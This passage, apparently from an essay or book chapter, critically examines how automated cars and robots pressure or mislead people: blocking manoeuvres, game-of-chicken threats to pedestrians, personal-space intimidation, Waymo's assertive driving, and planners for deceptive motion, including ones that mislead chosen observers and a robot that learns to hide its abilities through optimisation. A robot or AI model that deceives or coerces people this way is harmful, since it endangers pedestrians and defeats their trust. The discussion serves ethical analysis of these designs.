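Wang and colleagues propose a similar manoeuvre meant to help the driver. In their simulation, a driver who wants to go fast is following an automated car in the outer lane of a two-lane highway, and would do better in the inner lane. The automated car cannot learn the driver's preferred speed by watching alone, because anyone stuck behind a car doing 20 metres per second will also do about 20. It therefore alternates between five seconds of watching and five seconds of testing the driver's reactions. The driver's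 preferred speed was 25 metres per second. After 50 seconds, the automated car's best estimate was 23.6, while a car that only watched estimated 19.9.

The team wanted the car to get any driver who wanted to go faster than 23 metres per second to change lanes. The car approached the widest gap in the inner lane's traffic and slowed down in front of the driver, who changed lanes shortly afterwards. The driver's speed rose by 20 per cent.

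This gain is less impressive than it looks. The driver was slow only because of the automated car in front, which could perhaps have achieved much the same by speeding up or changing lanes itself. Wang and colleagues argue that signals would not work because drivers are too self-centred to move over, but they did not test this in their simulation. Their simulated driver was also a mathematical model that could not get angry or fail to notice the car braking.

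At the original speeds, the driver has a real choice. Following a car at 20 metres per second instead of driving at 25 adds 100 seconds over ten kilometres, which some people would accept for a quiet drive. If the car slows to 10 metres per second, the delay grows to ten minutes, which hardly anyone would accept. No exact speed marks the point where the choice stops being real, but the car's response when the driver stays put also matters. A car that was only nudging would not slow further. A car whose planner is rewarded only when the driver leaves has an incentive to keep slowing down. The driver can then end the pressure only by complying, and so no longer has a real choice, even if the pressure began mildly. If the inner lane is full, the driver cannot even comply.

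The second manoeuvre that Wang and colleagues simulated is much closer to a nudge, because it gives the driver a new option, whereas the blocking car makes an existing one worse. The human driver's lane is about to end, and the gaps in the next lane are too small for the driver. The automated car moves over first, then slows down to open a gap, and the driver merges into it. Testing the driver's reactions helped here as well. The car that did this estimated that the driver wanted a gap of about 48 metres, while a car that only watched estimated 109 metres. The first car could therefore open a smaller gap, and the other traffic had to brake and accelerate 38 per cent less. The cars behind still have to slow down to make room.

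### Whether some influence is unavoidable

Defenders of nudging often argue that influence is inevitable. A doctor has to describe a risk somehow, and a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so they may as well choose the arrangement that helps people. The argument seems even stronger for robots, because wherever a robot stands, some people will have to walk around it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with an example. Jones is taking the subway to a job interview, and the car is so full that he is bound to bump into other passengers. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Jones could not avoid bumping into people, but that does not excuse this bump. Similarly, the fact that some accidental influence is unavoidable does not by itself justify influencing people on purpose.

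The story shows that deliberate influence isn't excused just because some influence is inevitable, but it doesn't show that deliberate influence is always wrong. Jones's bump deprives the rival of an interview, benefits Jones, and is much harder than the jostling everyone else puts up with. If Jones had to lean one way or the other and deliberately leaned towards the side where people had more room, nobody would object. Similarly, a robot choosing where to wait often has no neutral place to stand, and a random choice would be no more respectful than choosing the place that leaves people the most room.

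The blocking car is more like Jones in the original story. Any car holds up the traffic behind it somewhat, but one that drives at 15 metres per second instead of 20 to make someone leave adds an avoidable delay. The car can be excused as unavoidably influencing others only for the influence it would have had by simply making its journey, so the extra delay needs a different justification. Lazar and colleagues can argue that shorter queues would benefit everyone, including the driver who has to move, whereas Jones can offer his rival no similar benefit. But the benefit has to be large enough to justify the pressure, and their evidence for it comes from a simulation without real drivers.

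Accidental bumps on the subway fall on passengers more or less at random, but a fleet of robots running the same software tends to make the same choice every time. Suppose a company's robots always wait beside dropped kerbs because these are easier for their wheels. They will mostly obstruct people who also need the dropped kerb, such as wheelchair users. Nobody intended this, and each robot did have to wait somewhere, but the company can no longer call the obstruction unavoidable once it knows about the pattern and has another place to put its robots.

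## Crowding: pressing people to give way

Some engineers argue that machines need to be able to pressure people, because people will otherwise learn never to give way. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* summarises an early version of this argument, which Adam Millard-Ball, then an assistant professor of environmental studies, made about cars in 2016. Pedestrians crossing a road without a traffic light know that hardly any driver wants to hit them, but a driver might be distracted, drunk or a sociopath, so they usually wait for a gap. If self-driving cars always stop, pedestrians can step out whenever they like. Millard-Ball compared being a passenger in such a car to travelling through streets full of unsupervised small children.

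Millard-Ball described three ways this could turn out, according to Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*. Pedestrians might take over town centres, with cars dropping their passengers at the edge. Cities might protect traffic with fences and fines, and hold pedestrians liable for most accidents. Or people might keep driving themselves, because a self-driving car would be too slow. Millard-Ball thought planners could use the first outcome to make streets better for walking, and did not regard it as a disaster.

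The argument is a prediction from a model, and there is still fairly little evidence for it. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) cites a questionnaire and a video analysis as evidence that pedestrians "may" take advantage of cars that always yield. On pavements, however, pedestrians in Seoul and Milton Keynes mostly made way for delivery robots that they could have blocked without risk. This suggests that people don't exploit a machine just because they can, though they might be less courteous to a large fleet.

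The pedestrian's location also matters. At a crossing where pedestrians have priority, a car that stops for every pedestrian is obeying the law, and nobody is taking advantage of the car.

### A game of chicken with one turn

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) proposed that an automated car should bargain over who goes first by sometimes not yielding. Its model builds on the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

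A single-turn version shows how the threat works. Suppose a pedestrian and a car are about to reach the same spot, and each must yield or insist without knowing what the other will do. Either one loses 1 second by yielding. If both insist, they clash, and each loses the equivalent of U seconds. The table gives the pedestrian's loss first and the car's second.

| | Car yields | Car insists |
|---|---|---|
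| Pedestrian yields | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Pedestrian insists | 0, 1 | U, U |

Let q be the probability that the car insists, and U the number of seconds each side loses in a clash. A pedestrian who yields loses 1 second, and one who insists loses qU seconds on average. The pedestrian should therefore always insist if q is less than 1/U and always yield if q is more than 1/U. The same is true of the car. When each insists with a probability of exactly 1/U, neither can do better by changing strategy, and both insist at once with a probability of 1/U². This happens in 0.01 per cent of encounters if U is 100, and in 11 per cent if U is 3.

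The game has two other equilibria, in which one side always insists and the other always yields. If a car stops for everyone and pedestrians know it will, they are in the equilibrium where pedestrians always insist.

In the model, the car gains nothing by moving from the equilibrium in which it always yields to the mixed one. With U at 100, it still yields 99 times in 100, so its average delay is 0.99 seconds, and clashes add another 0.01. Its total loss is 1 second, the same as before, while the pedestrian's loss rises from zero to 1 second.

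An operator can do better by committing in advance to how often its cars insist. If pedestrians know that every car in a fleet insists slightly more often than 1/U, they should all yield. They should also all yield if they know that the cars never do, and then the cars never have to slow down. The operator loses nothing by making this threat as long as every pedestrian sees the car and believes the threat. A single human driver can't easily make such a commitment, but a company that installs the same software in thousands of cars can.

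### Sequential Chicken

Real encounters last several seconds, and each side can see what the other is doing. Fox and colleagues' model, Sequential Chicken, therefore repeats the choice as the car and pedestrian approach each other. It divides each path into boxes. The car is y boxes from the point where the paths cross, and the pedestrian is x boxes away. On every turn, each moves either one box (SLOW) or two (FAST). They collide if both are in the last two boxes, numbered 1 and 0, at the same time.

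The value of a position is what each side can expect from it in seconds, if both play as well as possible. It depends on the values of the four positions that could come next:

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Car SLOW | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| Car FAST | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

The value v(y, x) is the equilibrium value of this small game, with a penalty for the time each turn takes. The definition is recursive, since each of the four entries is itself the value of another such game. The recursion ends because both sides always move forward, so they must eventually collide or pass each other. The software works backwards from those outcomes.

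When a car and a pedestrian are both three boxes away and both go FAST, they land in box 1 together and clash. If both go SLOW, they land in box 2, where every move takes them into box 1 or box 0, so they clash on the next turn. They avoid a clash only if one goes FAST and the other goes SLOW. Without communicating, each does best to go SLOW with a probability of just under a half, and they still clash about half the time. With U at 100, the position is worth roughly minus 50 seconds to each of them. The software uses that figure in the game for four boxes away, then repeats the process for each greater distance.

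This gives both sides a strong reason to settle the matter earlier. In the full solution, the probability of slowing down on each turn starts low and rises towards a half as the two get closer. As soon as one slows and the other doesn't, the contest ends and the faster one goes first. Most encounters end that way, long before the last few boxes, but the probability that neither gives way never reaches zero. Fox and colleagues found that optimal play must include some chance of letting a collision happen, because otherwise the threat would not be credible.

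Their result assumes that each side can show its intentions only by how it moves. They suggest that other signals could reduce the risk, which would weaken the case for threats wherever a light or a spoken message works.

The longer game has the same problem, at least when both sides have equal stakes. If slowing down is one of the car's optimal choices, the car's expected loss from delay and collisions together is at least as large as the loss from slowing down. The car gets through more often than one that always yields, but a higher risk of hitting someone offsets the time it saves.

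### Replacing the collision with discomfort

Camara and Fox accept that deliberately allowing occasional crashes would be unethical. They add that a court might treat a resulting death as premeditated, and therefore as murder rather than manslaughter. But the equations work with any penalty the vehicle can impose, so they looked for a milder one. Options discussed included spraying water at people who deliberately block the vehicle and embarrassing them with a horn. Camara and Fox chose to explore making "over-assertive pedestrians" uncomfortable by invading their personal space.

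They started from proxemics, the study of how close people like to be to one another. In 1966 the anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into four zones: intimate (up to 0.45 metres), personal (up to 1.2 metres), social (up to 3.6 metres) and public (beyond that). A vehicle that comes within a metre of someone causes them slight discomfort without touching them.

In the one-turn game, a smaller penalty has to occur more often to have the same effect. Suppose a vehicle has 1,000 contested encounters a day. If a clash is a collision with a penalty of 100 seconds, there will be about one every ten days. If a clash is an invasion of personal space with a penalty of 3 seconds, there will be about 111 a day. The second arrangement raises each pedestrian's expected penalty per encounter from 0.01 seconds to a third of a second, but nobody gets hurt, which is a very good reason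 to prefer it.

It's also doubtful whether the discomfort can be separated from the threat of collision. Camara and Fox's own theory of personal space suggests that it can't. They divide the space in front of an approaching vehicle according to who is still able to prevent a collision. If the vehicle's speed is v, its reaction time τ, its width w, the friction of its tyres μ, gravity g and the pedestrian's speed s, the two boundaries are:

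d_crash = vτ + v²/(2μg)

d_escape = vw/s

The vehicle can't stop in time if the pedestrian is closer than d_crash. A pedestrian further away than d_escape can get across the vehicle's path without help. Camara and Fox call the range between these distances the trust zone, where the vehicle can still prevent a collision but the pedestrian can't. When they set the vehicle's speed to a pedestrian's walking speed, the trust zone matched Hall's social zone to within 4 per cent.

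If that match is more than a coincidence, people dislike closeness partly because it leaves them dependent on what the other party does next. A vehicle that drives up to someone to make them uncomfortable would then work by making their safety depend on its next move, and their discomfort would be a mild fear of being hit. This may not be the whole explanation, because the theory has so far been checked only against Hall's measurements. People also dislike a stranger standing too close in a lift, even when they have no fear of being hit.

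The law on small deliberate penalties is unclear. Camara and Fox write that there is "almost no precedent" for engineers designing systems to deliberately harm members of the public, even to help a larger number of others. The closest case they could find was a Facebook experiment that showed some users sad news without their consent, which drew wide criticism in 2014.

### Twenty-seven people and a very slow car

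Soni and Fox were the first to test Sequential Chicken with people and a real automated vehicle. They limited a small one-passenger car to 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of normal walking speed. They slowed the participants by a similar proportion by having them put one foot in every tile of a marked path. Twenty-seven people made 20 crossings each, with each crossing lasting one to two minutes. Printed instructions told participants that the car would behave like a human driver, either letting them pass or trying to pass in front.

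In the game, the car treated a collision as being as bad as a 100-second delay. Every half-second it checked whether it and the pedestrian were on course to meet and, if so, chose between its full speed and half of it. It never swerved or decided to stop. For the car to play the game, Soni and Fox had to hide pedestrians from its usual obstacle detection, so its planned path went straight through them. An experimenter sat inside holding down a switch that cut power to the motors if released.

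The team recorded 5,773 data points, of which 572 were contested, meaning that someone had to give way. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57 per cent of these and the car in 43 per cent. In 26 per cent of the contested points, the pedestrian slowed down immediately. The car hit nobody, but the experimenter made three emergency stops. The participants involved said they had been testing the emergency stop switch and would have been less aggressive without it.

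After a pedestrian won, Soni and Fox started the car closer for the next crossing, and after a pedestrian lost, they started it further away. This produced many close contests, as they intended, but it also pushed the results towards an even split, so the 57 per cent doesn't show who would win on a street. They also didn't compare the car with one that always yields, so the experiment can't show how much time the threat saved.

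People became more likely to yield as the distance shrank, much as the model predicts. The model fit well from about 4 metres down to 1 metre. Closer than 1 metre, it predicts that people will yield about half the time, but nearly everyone yielded. Few people got that close without already having yielded, so Soni and Fox consider the difference unimportant in practice.

The clash cost that best fitted the pedestrians' behaviour was only 3 seconds. Soni and Fox call this surprisingly small, since people would presumably value avoiding a real traffic collision at something like millions of seconds. They suggest that the car was too slow to do much harm, that the participants knew someone could stop it, and that the boxes were large enough for a near miss to count as a clash. People may therefore have been avoiding discomfort more than injury.

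The earlier experiments make the explanation about safety more convincing. Camara and Fox report that the best-fitting clash cost was also about 3 seconds when pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory. It was close to infinite in virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit the participant at a realistic speed. The number seems to depend mainly on how dangerous the situation feels. Soni and Fox describe their study as the first real-world validation of the virtual reality results, but the two agree only on the general pattern of yielding, and their clash costs differ enormously. A company that used the slow car's figure of 3 seconds in a fast car would badly underestimate how frightened people will be.

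Soni and Fox say that the setting was necessarily artificial and that their model allows no swerving, a limitation that matters for a delivery robot on a pavement. They suggest next testing the controller on delivery robots that meet members of the public who are not in an experiment. Those people would not have read instructions or consented to play, and there might be nobody on board with a switch.

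### Horns, voices and touch

Delivery robots can already put pressure on people without using game theory. A recorded request to let the robot pass is persuasion, at least the first time, since it gives a true reason and is easy to ignore. A car horn is harder to classify, because people have learned to associate the sound with a vehicle that may be about to hit them, and a knee-high robot that uses it triggers a fear that its weight doesn't justify.

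The robot in *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* went further by touching people to clear its path, as well as speaking to them and drawing in its arm. A light tap on the arm can be a request for attention, much like a spoken "excuse me". If the robot keeps pushing until the person moves, it bypasses the person's choice. In Kiener's terms, such a shove is physical coercion, whereas a threat is volitional coercion. Whether a touch is a request or coercion depends on how hard the robot presses, whether it withdraws if the person stays put, and whether the person has somewhere to go.

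### Assertive cars on public streets

The best-known case of assertive driving by machines is Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Bindley (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said that assertiveness was necessary to operate at scale in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. One regular passenger told Bindley about getting stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture, but said that the cars now go around obstacles readily and sometimes come closer to other cars than a human driver would.

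Pedestrians' reports are less favourable. When Marc Schreiber was in a crosswalk in front of a Waymo, the car started to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. A year earlier, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler had written in the Washington Post that Waymos often drove past when he stepped onto a marked crosswalk near his home. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that he recorded more than a dozen Waymos doing this in one week. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* quotes him as saying that it happened even when he was stuck on a small median halfway across.

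A CNN investigation in 2026 reviewed government records, lawsuits, complaints and videos covering hundreds of alleged incidents involving Waymo vehicles, including failures to yield. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, reports that San Francisco residents described close calls involving schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that such incidents occur in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

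These accounts show that the behaviour happens, but not how often. Fowler filmed the cars that failed to stop, and we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many did stop. People who have had a frightening encounter are also more likely to complain than people who crossed without incident. Fowler's report appeared a year before Bindley's, so a later push for assertiveness can't explain what he saw.

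The data on crashes are much better than the data on crowding. Waymo's figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with the 93 it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. Crashes causing any injury were 82 per cent below the human benchmark, and those causing serious injury or death were 95 per cent below it. Waymo adjusted the benchmarks for the streets its cars use, and also adjusted the any-injury benchmark for human crashes not reported to the police.

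Independent research supports the general conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and cautions that the San Francisco figure may reflect differences in which crashes people report to the police.

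Waymo called its data "unequivocal" in September 2026, and the case on injuries is very strong, but crash counts don't show how often the cars yield. If a car drives on and the pedestrian jumps back, nobody records a crash, so a fleet that successfully pressed everyone out of its way would have a low crash rate too. The figures also combine miles from before and after the cars became more assertive, so they can't isolate the effect of that change. Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses, which would have supplied some of the missing data, but the bill failed.

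A car that carried out the threats in Sequential Chicken would occasionally hit pedestrians. Waymo's cars injure a pedestrian in a crash only about once every 39 million miles, so if they are crowding people, they almost certainly don't carry out the threat when someone fails to give way.

### When pressure becomes coercion

Crowding is open pressure, like a teenager nagging for a phone. Because it isn't hidden, Susser and colleagues would not count it as manipulation. Whether it is coercion depends on how much worse off refusing would leave the person and what they were entitled to.

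On Wertheimer's account, a car coerces a pedestrian who has priority on a crosswalk if it keeps coming at them or displays a message that it will not stop. A car with a green light does not coerce a pedestrian who has to wait. But right of way only entitles the car to go first, not to hit someone who steps out when there is still room to brake.

A personal-space threat is less severe. Suppose a delivery robot waits within half a metre of a man looking in a shop window. If he knows that it will stop before touching him, he can stay where he is and put up with it, so the robot is pressuring him without coercing him. If he doesn't know, he has to decide as though it might hit him, and the threat can pressure him even though the designers would never have let the robot carry it out. Anderson's point about bluffs applies here, so the designers can't defend the robot by showing that it would have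 stopped.

Fowler's crosswalk case may not meet Nozick's conditions for coercion, which require someone who wants to stop the person from doing something. Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross. If so, the car drove on because it predicted that he would wait, not to make him wait.

But the prediction helps make itself true. Pedestrians stay back because the car isn't slowing down, and the car doesn't slow down because it predicts that they will stay back. If the software learned from encounters like these, the data would confirm its predictions even when the pedestrians had wanted to cross. Fowler lost a turn he was entitled to, just as he would have if the car had deliberately threatened him. He called it "classic Silicon Valley hubris" to put the company's prediction ahead of a law meant to protect him. At a crossing where the pedestrian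 has priority, it is more useful to predict what the person would do if the car were already slowing.

Schreiber's experience is easier to judge. The car didn't crowd him, because he had already passed the front of it and didn't have to give anything up when it accelerated. The acceleration did startle him, which is a reason to wait a moment longer.

The case would change if the car had edged forward while he was still in front of it. Edging is the mildest form of crowding and probably the most common, because it is gradual and easy to deny. A car may creep forward for several reasons that look alike from the crosswalk:

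- A parked van blocks its view, and it needs to see whether anyone is coming.
- It wants to show that it is next in line at a four-way stop, and will stop again if another driver goes first.
- Someone is crossing slowly in front of it, and moving closer makes them hurry.

In the first case, the car would creep forward even if nobody reacted, so it isn't relying on pressure. In the second, the other driver can refuse and lose a second or two, and both are in vehicles. In the third, creeping serves only to make the person walk faster, and they can refuse only by walking at their own pace in front of a moving car. Engineers can tell these cases apart by giving the planner a simulated pedestrian who never speeds up. If the car then stops creeping, it was doing so to hurry the pedestrian.

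A car that edges from 3 metres to 1 metre away from a pedestrian also loses 2 metres in which it could have stopped after a mistake. The pedestrian then depends more on the car and gets nothing in return.

### The comparison with human drivers

The most common defence of assertive machines is that human drivers do the same, and often do worse. *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025) supports this with a study of crossings without traffic lights, where drivers yielded to pedestrians 44 per cent of the time on roads with a 30 mph limit and 25 per cent of the time where the limit was 35. Only 3 per cent yielded when a driver coming the other way did not. Pixel Envy gives the limit on Fowler's road as 35 mph. If drivers there behave like those in the study, most would have driven past him too.

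This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that robotaxis have made crossings worse, and the crash figures strengthen it. It is weaker as a justification, because a pedestrian with priority is entitled to have cars yield more often than drivers usually do. If three-quarters of drivers break a rule, a company that programs its cars to match them has chosen to make cars that break it three-quarters of the time.

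A human driver who intimidates someone can be identified, fined or imprisoned. When Fowler wrote, California's police had no meaningful way to ticket a driverless car, though the state has since adopted rules that let them cite the operator. A human driver also decides each time whether to intimidate someone, and a raised hand or a look can change the driver's mind, whereas a software update changes how thousands of cars behave on the same day. An update could spread intimidation, but it could also make all of those cars stop at every marked crosswalk, which no campaign aimed at human drivers has achieved.

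Human drivers yield to some people more than others. In the same study, they yielded 54 per cent of the time to people with pushchairs or small children, the highest rate for any category, but only 17 to 25 per cent of the time to people on bicycles or scooters or pushing a bike. They also yielded more often to people in groups. A car trained to match the average yielding rate could stop favouring people with children, while one trained to match the rate for each category would learn to yield less often to people with bicycles.

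### People who cannot step aside

The game of chicken assumes that both players have similar amounts at stake, which is rarely true of a pedestrian and a car. Camara and Fox note that a pedestrian loses far more in a crash, and say that the weaker side therefore yields more often. Soni and Fox instead say that the pedestrian yields as often as if the stakes were equal, while the car yields less. In both accounts, the car goes first more often because it can do more damage. Camara and Fox add that this makes it rational for people in a hurry to buy large, heavy vehicles, at least until others do the same, and that taxes could discourage the resulting arms race.

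The one-turn game gives a third answer, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the mixed equilibrium, the car's probability of insisting equals the pedestrian's loss from yielding divided by the pedestrian's loss from clashing. A more fragile pedestrian would therefore meet a car that insists less often. But a pedestrian who needs five seconds to step back, instead of one, would meet a car that insists five times as often, because it takes a bigger threat to make that pedestrian yield. This should not be taken as advice, since the equilibrium only balances the two strategies and does not account for what either side deserves.

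The trust zone better shows who bears the pressure. Suppose a car 2 metres wide approaches at 9 metres per second (about 20 mph), with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.7. It needs about 7.7 metres to stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second can get clear of its path if the car is at least 12.9 metres away, so they depend entirely on the car for 5.2 metres of its approach, or about 0.6 seconds. Someone walking at 0.5 metres per second needs the car to be at least 36 metres away, so they depend on it for 28.3 metres, or more than three seconds.

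When a car comes up quickly and brakes late, the same movement therefore affects these two people very differently. The first may feel hurried, while the second can't get out of the way for three seconds and has to hope that the car has detected them. Setting the same minimum distance for everyone doesn't correct this, and neither does a rule that only counts collisions.

A planner could use a person's walking speed to give them more room or to press them harder. Camara and Fox suggest refining the model's estimates with features a car might observe, and the features they studied include age, gender and whether the pedestrian is distracted. They warn that predictions based on group membership may conflict with equality law. Removing age from the data would not be enough to stop a planner from pressing slower people harder. If slower people give way earlier because they know they can't get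 clear later, a planner rewarded for progress can learn from their speed alone that they are the easiest to move.

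## Deception: moving people with false signs

Crowding often depends on a bluff about whether the machine will stop. A machine can also create false beliefs from a distance, with a display, a recorded voice or a turn of the wheels. On the trickery account, this is manipulation even if nobody feels pressured.

### Motion that points to the wrong goal

Legible motion raises the probability that an observer gives to the robot's true goal. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, kept the same model of the observer but reversed the aim. Their planner looks for the path ξ that makes this total as small as possible, where G* is the true goal:

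∫ P(G* | ξ up to time t) dt

Take the robot in the lobby again, with two doors 10 metres away and 20° apart. It is going to the right-hand door, but it sets off 20° to the left of the left-hand one. After 4 metres it is 7.40 metres from its own door and 6.39 metres from the other, so the pedestrian gives the right-hand door a probability of:

exp(−7.40) / (exp(−7.40) + exp(−6.39)) ≈ 0.27

The pedestrian is now 73 per cent sure of the wrong door. Misleading the pedestrian takes longer than informing them, because the robot has to come back. The misleading trip is 1.4 metres longer than the direct route, and the legible detour added 39 centimetres.

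To see how people would deceive, the team asked six volunteers and a professional animator to draw misleading paths for a dot. In 67 per cent of cases, the volunteers exaggerated a movement towards the wrong goal. They switched back and forth between goals in 14 per cent and kept to the middle in about 5 per cent. The planner can imitate each strategy by using a different score. For example, it keeps to the middle if its score penalises any difference between the probabilities of the two goals.

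When 313 people watched these paths online, exaggeration misled them most and switching least. Some who saw the dot go straight up the middle were still certain that it was heading to one side. The method also worked when 120 people watched video of a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. When the arm finally turned towards its real target, some viewers explained the turn away, for instance as the hand getting into position.

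Twelve people then played against the arm in person. They had to guess which bottle it would take and grab that bottle first. After two practice rounds without deception, the arm feinted. Participants then rated it less trustworthy than before (p < 0.01) but a more skilled opponent (p < 0.001). One person kept trusting the robot because it had broken no rule. Others agreed that it had played fairly but trusted it less now that they knew it could trick them.

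Only seven of the 12 thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Three thought the arm had to move that way, and two thought a programmer had scripted the movement. Trust seemed to fall further among those who saw the movement as deliberate, but the groups are too small to be sure. If people often mistake deception for clumsiness, a company could mislead them for some time before anyone complained.

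Simple lies become less effective with repetition. In a final online experiment, 51 people saw six rounds each. Exaggeration fooled everyone in the first round but far fewer people by the sixth. Dragan and colleagues also tested a strategy from game theory that lies in the first round, then chooses at random between lying and being legible. It fooled people more often overall than constant exaggeration or constant ambiguity, because the honest rounds gave people a reason to keep believing the robot. If a fleet of robots nearly always signaled honestly, its rare lies would be very convincing.

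Hiding a goal is useful against someone who would compete for it, like the players grabbing bottles, but much less useful with pedestrians who are willing to make way, since they can do so more easily if they know where the robot is going. The false belief that would help a delivery robot or a car is usually about whether it will stop. The same mathematics applies if the observer is choosing between "it will stop" and "it will not stop" instead of between two doors. If a car plans to yield but delays braking until the last comfortable moment, pedestrians will think it unlikely to stop, and some will give up their turn.

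Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot that can plan deceptive motion can use the same calculation to measure how misleading an ordinary path is, and so avoid deceiving people by accident.

### Legible to some people, misleading to others

A robot may have reason to inform one observer and mislead another. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, published a planner for this in February 2026, called DUBIOUS. Its designers give each observer o a region that the observer can see and a weight M_o between −1 and 1. The weight is positive for observers the robot should inform and negative for those it should mislead. If L_o is the legibility of the part of the path that the observer sees, the aim is to maximise:

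sum over positive observers of M_o · L_o + sum over negative observers of |M_o| · (1 − L_o)

The software implements a simplified version of this aim. For negative observers, it can either head towards a decoy goal while they watch or stay out of their sight.

In one test, a positive and a negative observer watched overlapping areas in front of the goals. A straight path had a legibility of 0.438 for both observers. The planner found a path that scored 0.540 for the positive observer and zero for the negative one, who never saw the robot. With the decoy strategy, the scores were 0.539 for the positive observer and 0.294 for the negative one.

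The planner did worse when one observer's whole view lay inside the other's. With weights of 1 and −0.25, the scores were 0.390 for the positive observer and 0.400 for the negative one, compared with 0.431 and 0.442 for a straight path. The small negative weight on one observer therefore left the positive observer with less information than a straight path that wasn't designed to communicate. On an open pavement most people can see the same robot, so motion meant to fool one of them will mislead others too.

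These scores come from the mathematical observer model, and no people took part. The planner also assumes that observers stay still and that it has accurate information about what each one can see and whether to trust them.

Using such a planner to hide a delivery robot's destination from a thief seems reasonable. But the designers choose the weight, and the formula would also let a company assign a negative weight to ordinary pedestrians, to make them uncertain enough to leave the robot more room.

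### Deception that nobody designed

Dragan's and Yammanuru's teams set out to build deceptive planners, but a planner can also become deceptive by optimizing its own score. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows this with a robot and a person setting a table.

The robot and the person have two turns. In each turn, one of them can bring up to two plates. Both gain a point for every plate on the table at the end. For the effort of carrying u plates in one turn, the robot loses 0.2u² points and the person loses 0.25u². The person doesn't know the robot's figure of 0.2.

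If the person did know it, the robot would bring two plates each turn and the person none. The robot would score 4 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 2.4, and the person 4.

The robot does better by bringing only one plate. A second plate in the same turn adds one point but subtracts three times the robot's effort figure, so a robot that was not trying to influence anyone would stop at one plate only if its figure were above a third. A trusting person therefore concludes that the robot finds plates hard to carry and brings two in the next turn. With three plates on the table, the robot scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the person scores 3 − 1 = 2. The robot gains 0.4 points by hiding what it can do, and the person loses 2.

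The planner predicts what the person will infer from each action and chooses the action that gives it the best score, so the robot misleads the person even though nobody programmed it to. Suspicion only sometimes protects the person. If a perfectly rational person already expects the work to be easy for the robot, they aren't fooled and the robot carries all four plates, but if they start with no idea how hard the work is for it, they still end up carrying two.

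A car could benefit in a similar way. If it always braked gently in ordinary traffic, people might conclude that it needed a long distance to stop, and so leave it more room than necessary.

Losey and Sadigh also had ten people use a keyboard to balance a simulated pole on a cart while a virtual robot pushed too. One version of the robot always helped. The other first pushed the pole off balance so that the person would take over. People worked harder with the second version, although the pole stayed up for less time. They were wrongly less inclined to agree that this robot's goal was to keep the pole upright (3.45 against 5.60 on a seven-point scale), yet they felt they understood it about as well as the helpful one. The researchers had scripted the misleading push, so the experiment shows that such an action can fool people, while the evidence that deception can emerge without scripting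 comes from the calculations.

Losey and Sadigh see a use for this kind of deception in rehabilitation, where patients may let a robot do too much of the work. In another simulation, of a robot and a person pushing a table, misleading the person reduced effort and error for both. The person can therefore gain or lose from the deception, depending on what the designers reward the robot for.

Rewarding trust is one possible remedy. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes a planner that deliberately lowered a person's trust when its model predicted that distrustful people would do the opposite of what it recommended. Adding a reward for high trust corrected this, but the reward had less effect when only a few interactions remained. A pedestrian may meet a particular robot only once, for a few seconds, so a reward for that pedestrian's future trust would do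 little to prevent deception.

Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) found in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* that a robot's best policy can be to conceal an ability, even when the robot and the person have exactly the same aim. Showing the ability takes time, and the person may be slow to learn from it, so in short tasks a capable robot can do better by behaving just like a less capable one.

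In one experiment, 13 people built towers with a robot arm that could sometimes lift any block and sometimes only the small ones. With a transparent robot, people correctly identified which kind of arm they had in 75 per cent of trials. With an opaque one, they were right in 48 per cent, no better than guessing, but they scored more points (p < 0.001) and liked the robot about as much. Thirty people who shared control of a simulated car online also scored higher with the opaque version.

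The scoring helps to explain the result. The team earned half a point when both chose blocks of the same size and colour and lost half a point otherwise, so a robot that always made the same choice was easier to work with. People did not know its abilities, but they could predict its actions. They also knew that there were two kinds of robot, so the opaque one left them uncertain without giving them a false belief. This makes withholding information much easier to defend here than in the case of the plate-carrying robot. The defence depends on the person and the robot sharing a goal, which they do not when a pedestrian and a delivery robot are each trying to go first.

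### Three kinds of robotic deception

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, defines robotic deception without assuming that robots have intentions. A robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to it, usually because the signal is false or misleading, and this serves some further end of the robot or of a third party. Danaher then sorts cases by what the signal is about:

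- **External state deception** misleads people about the world outside the robot.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has an ability or internal state that it lacks.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals an ability or internal state that it has.
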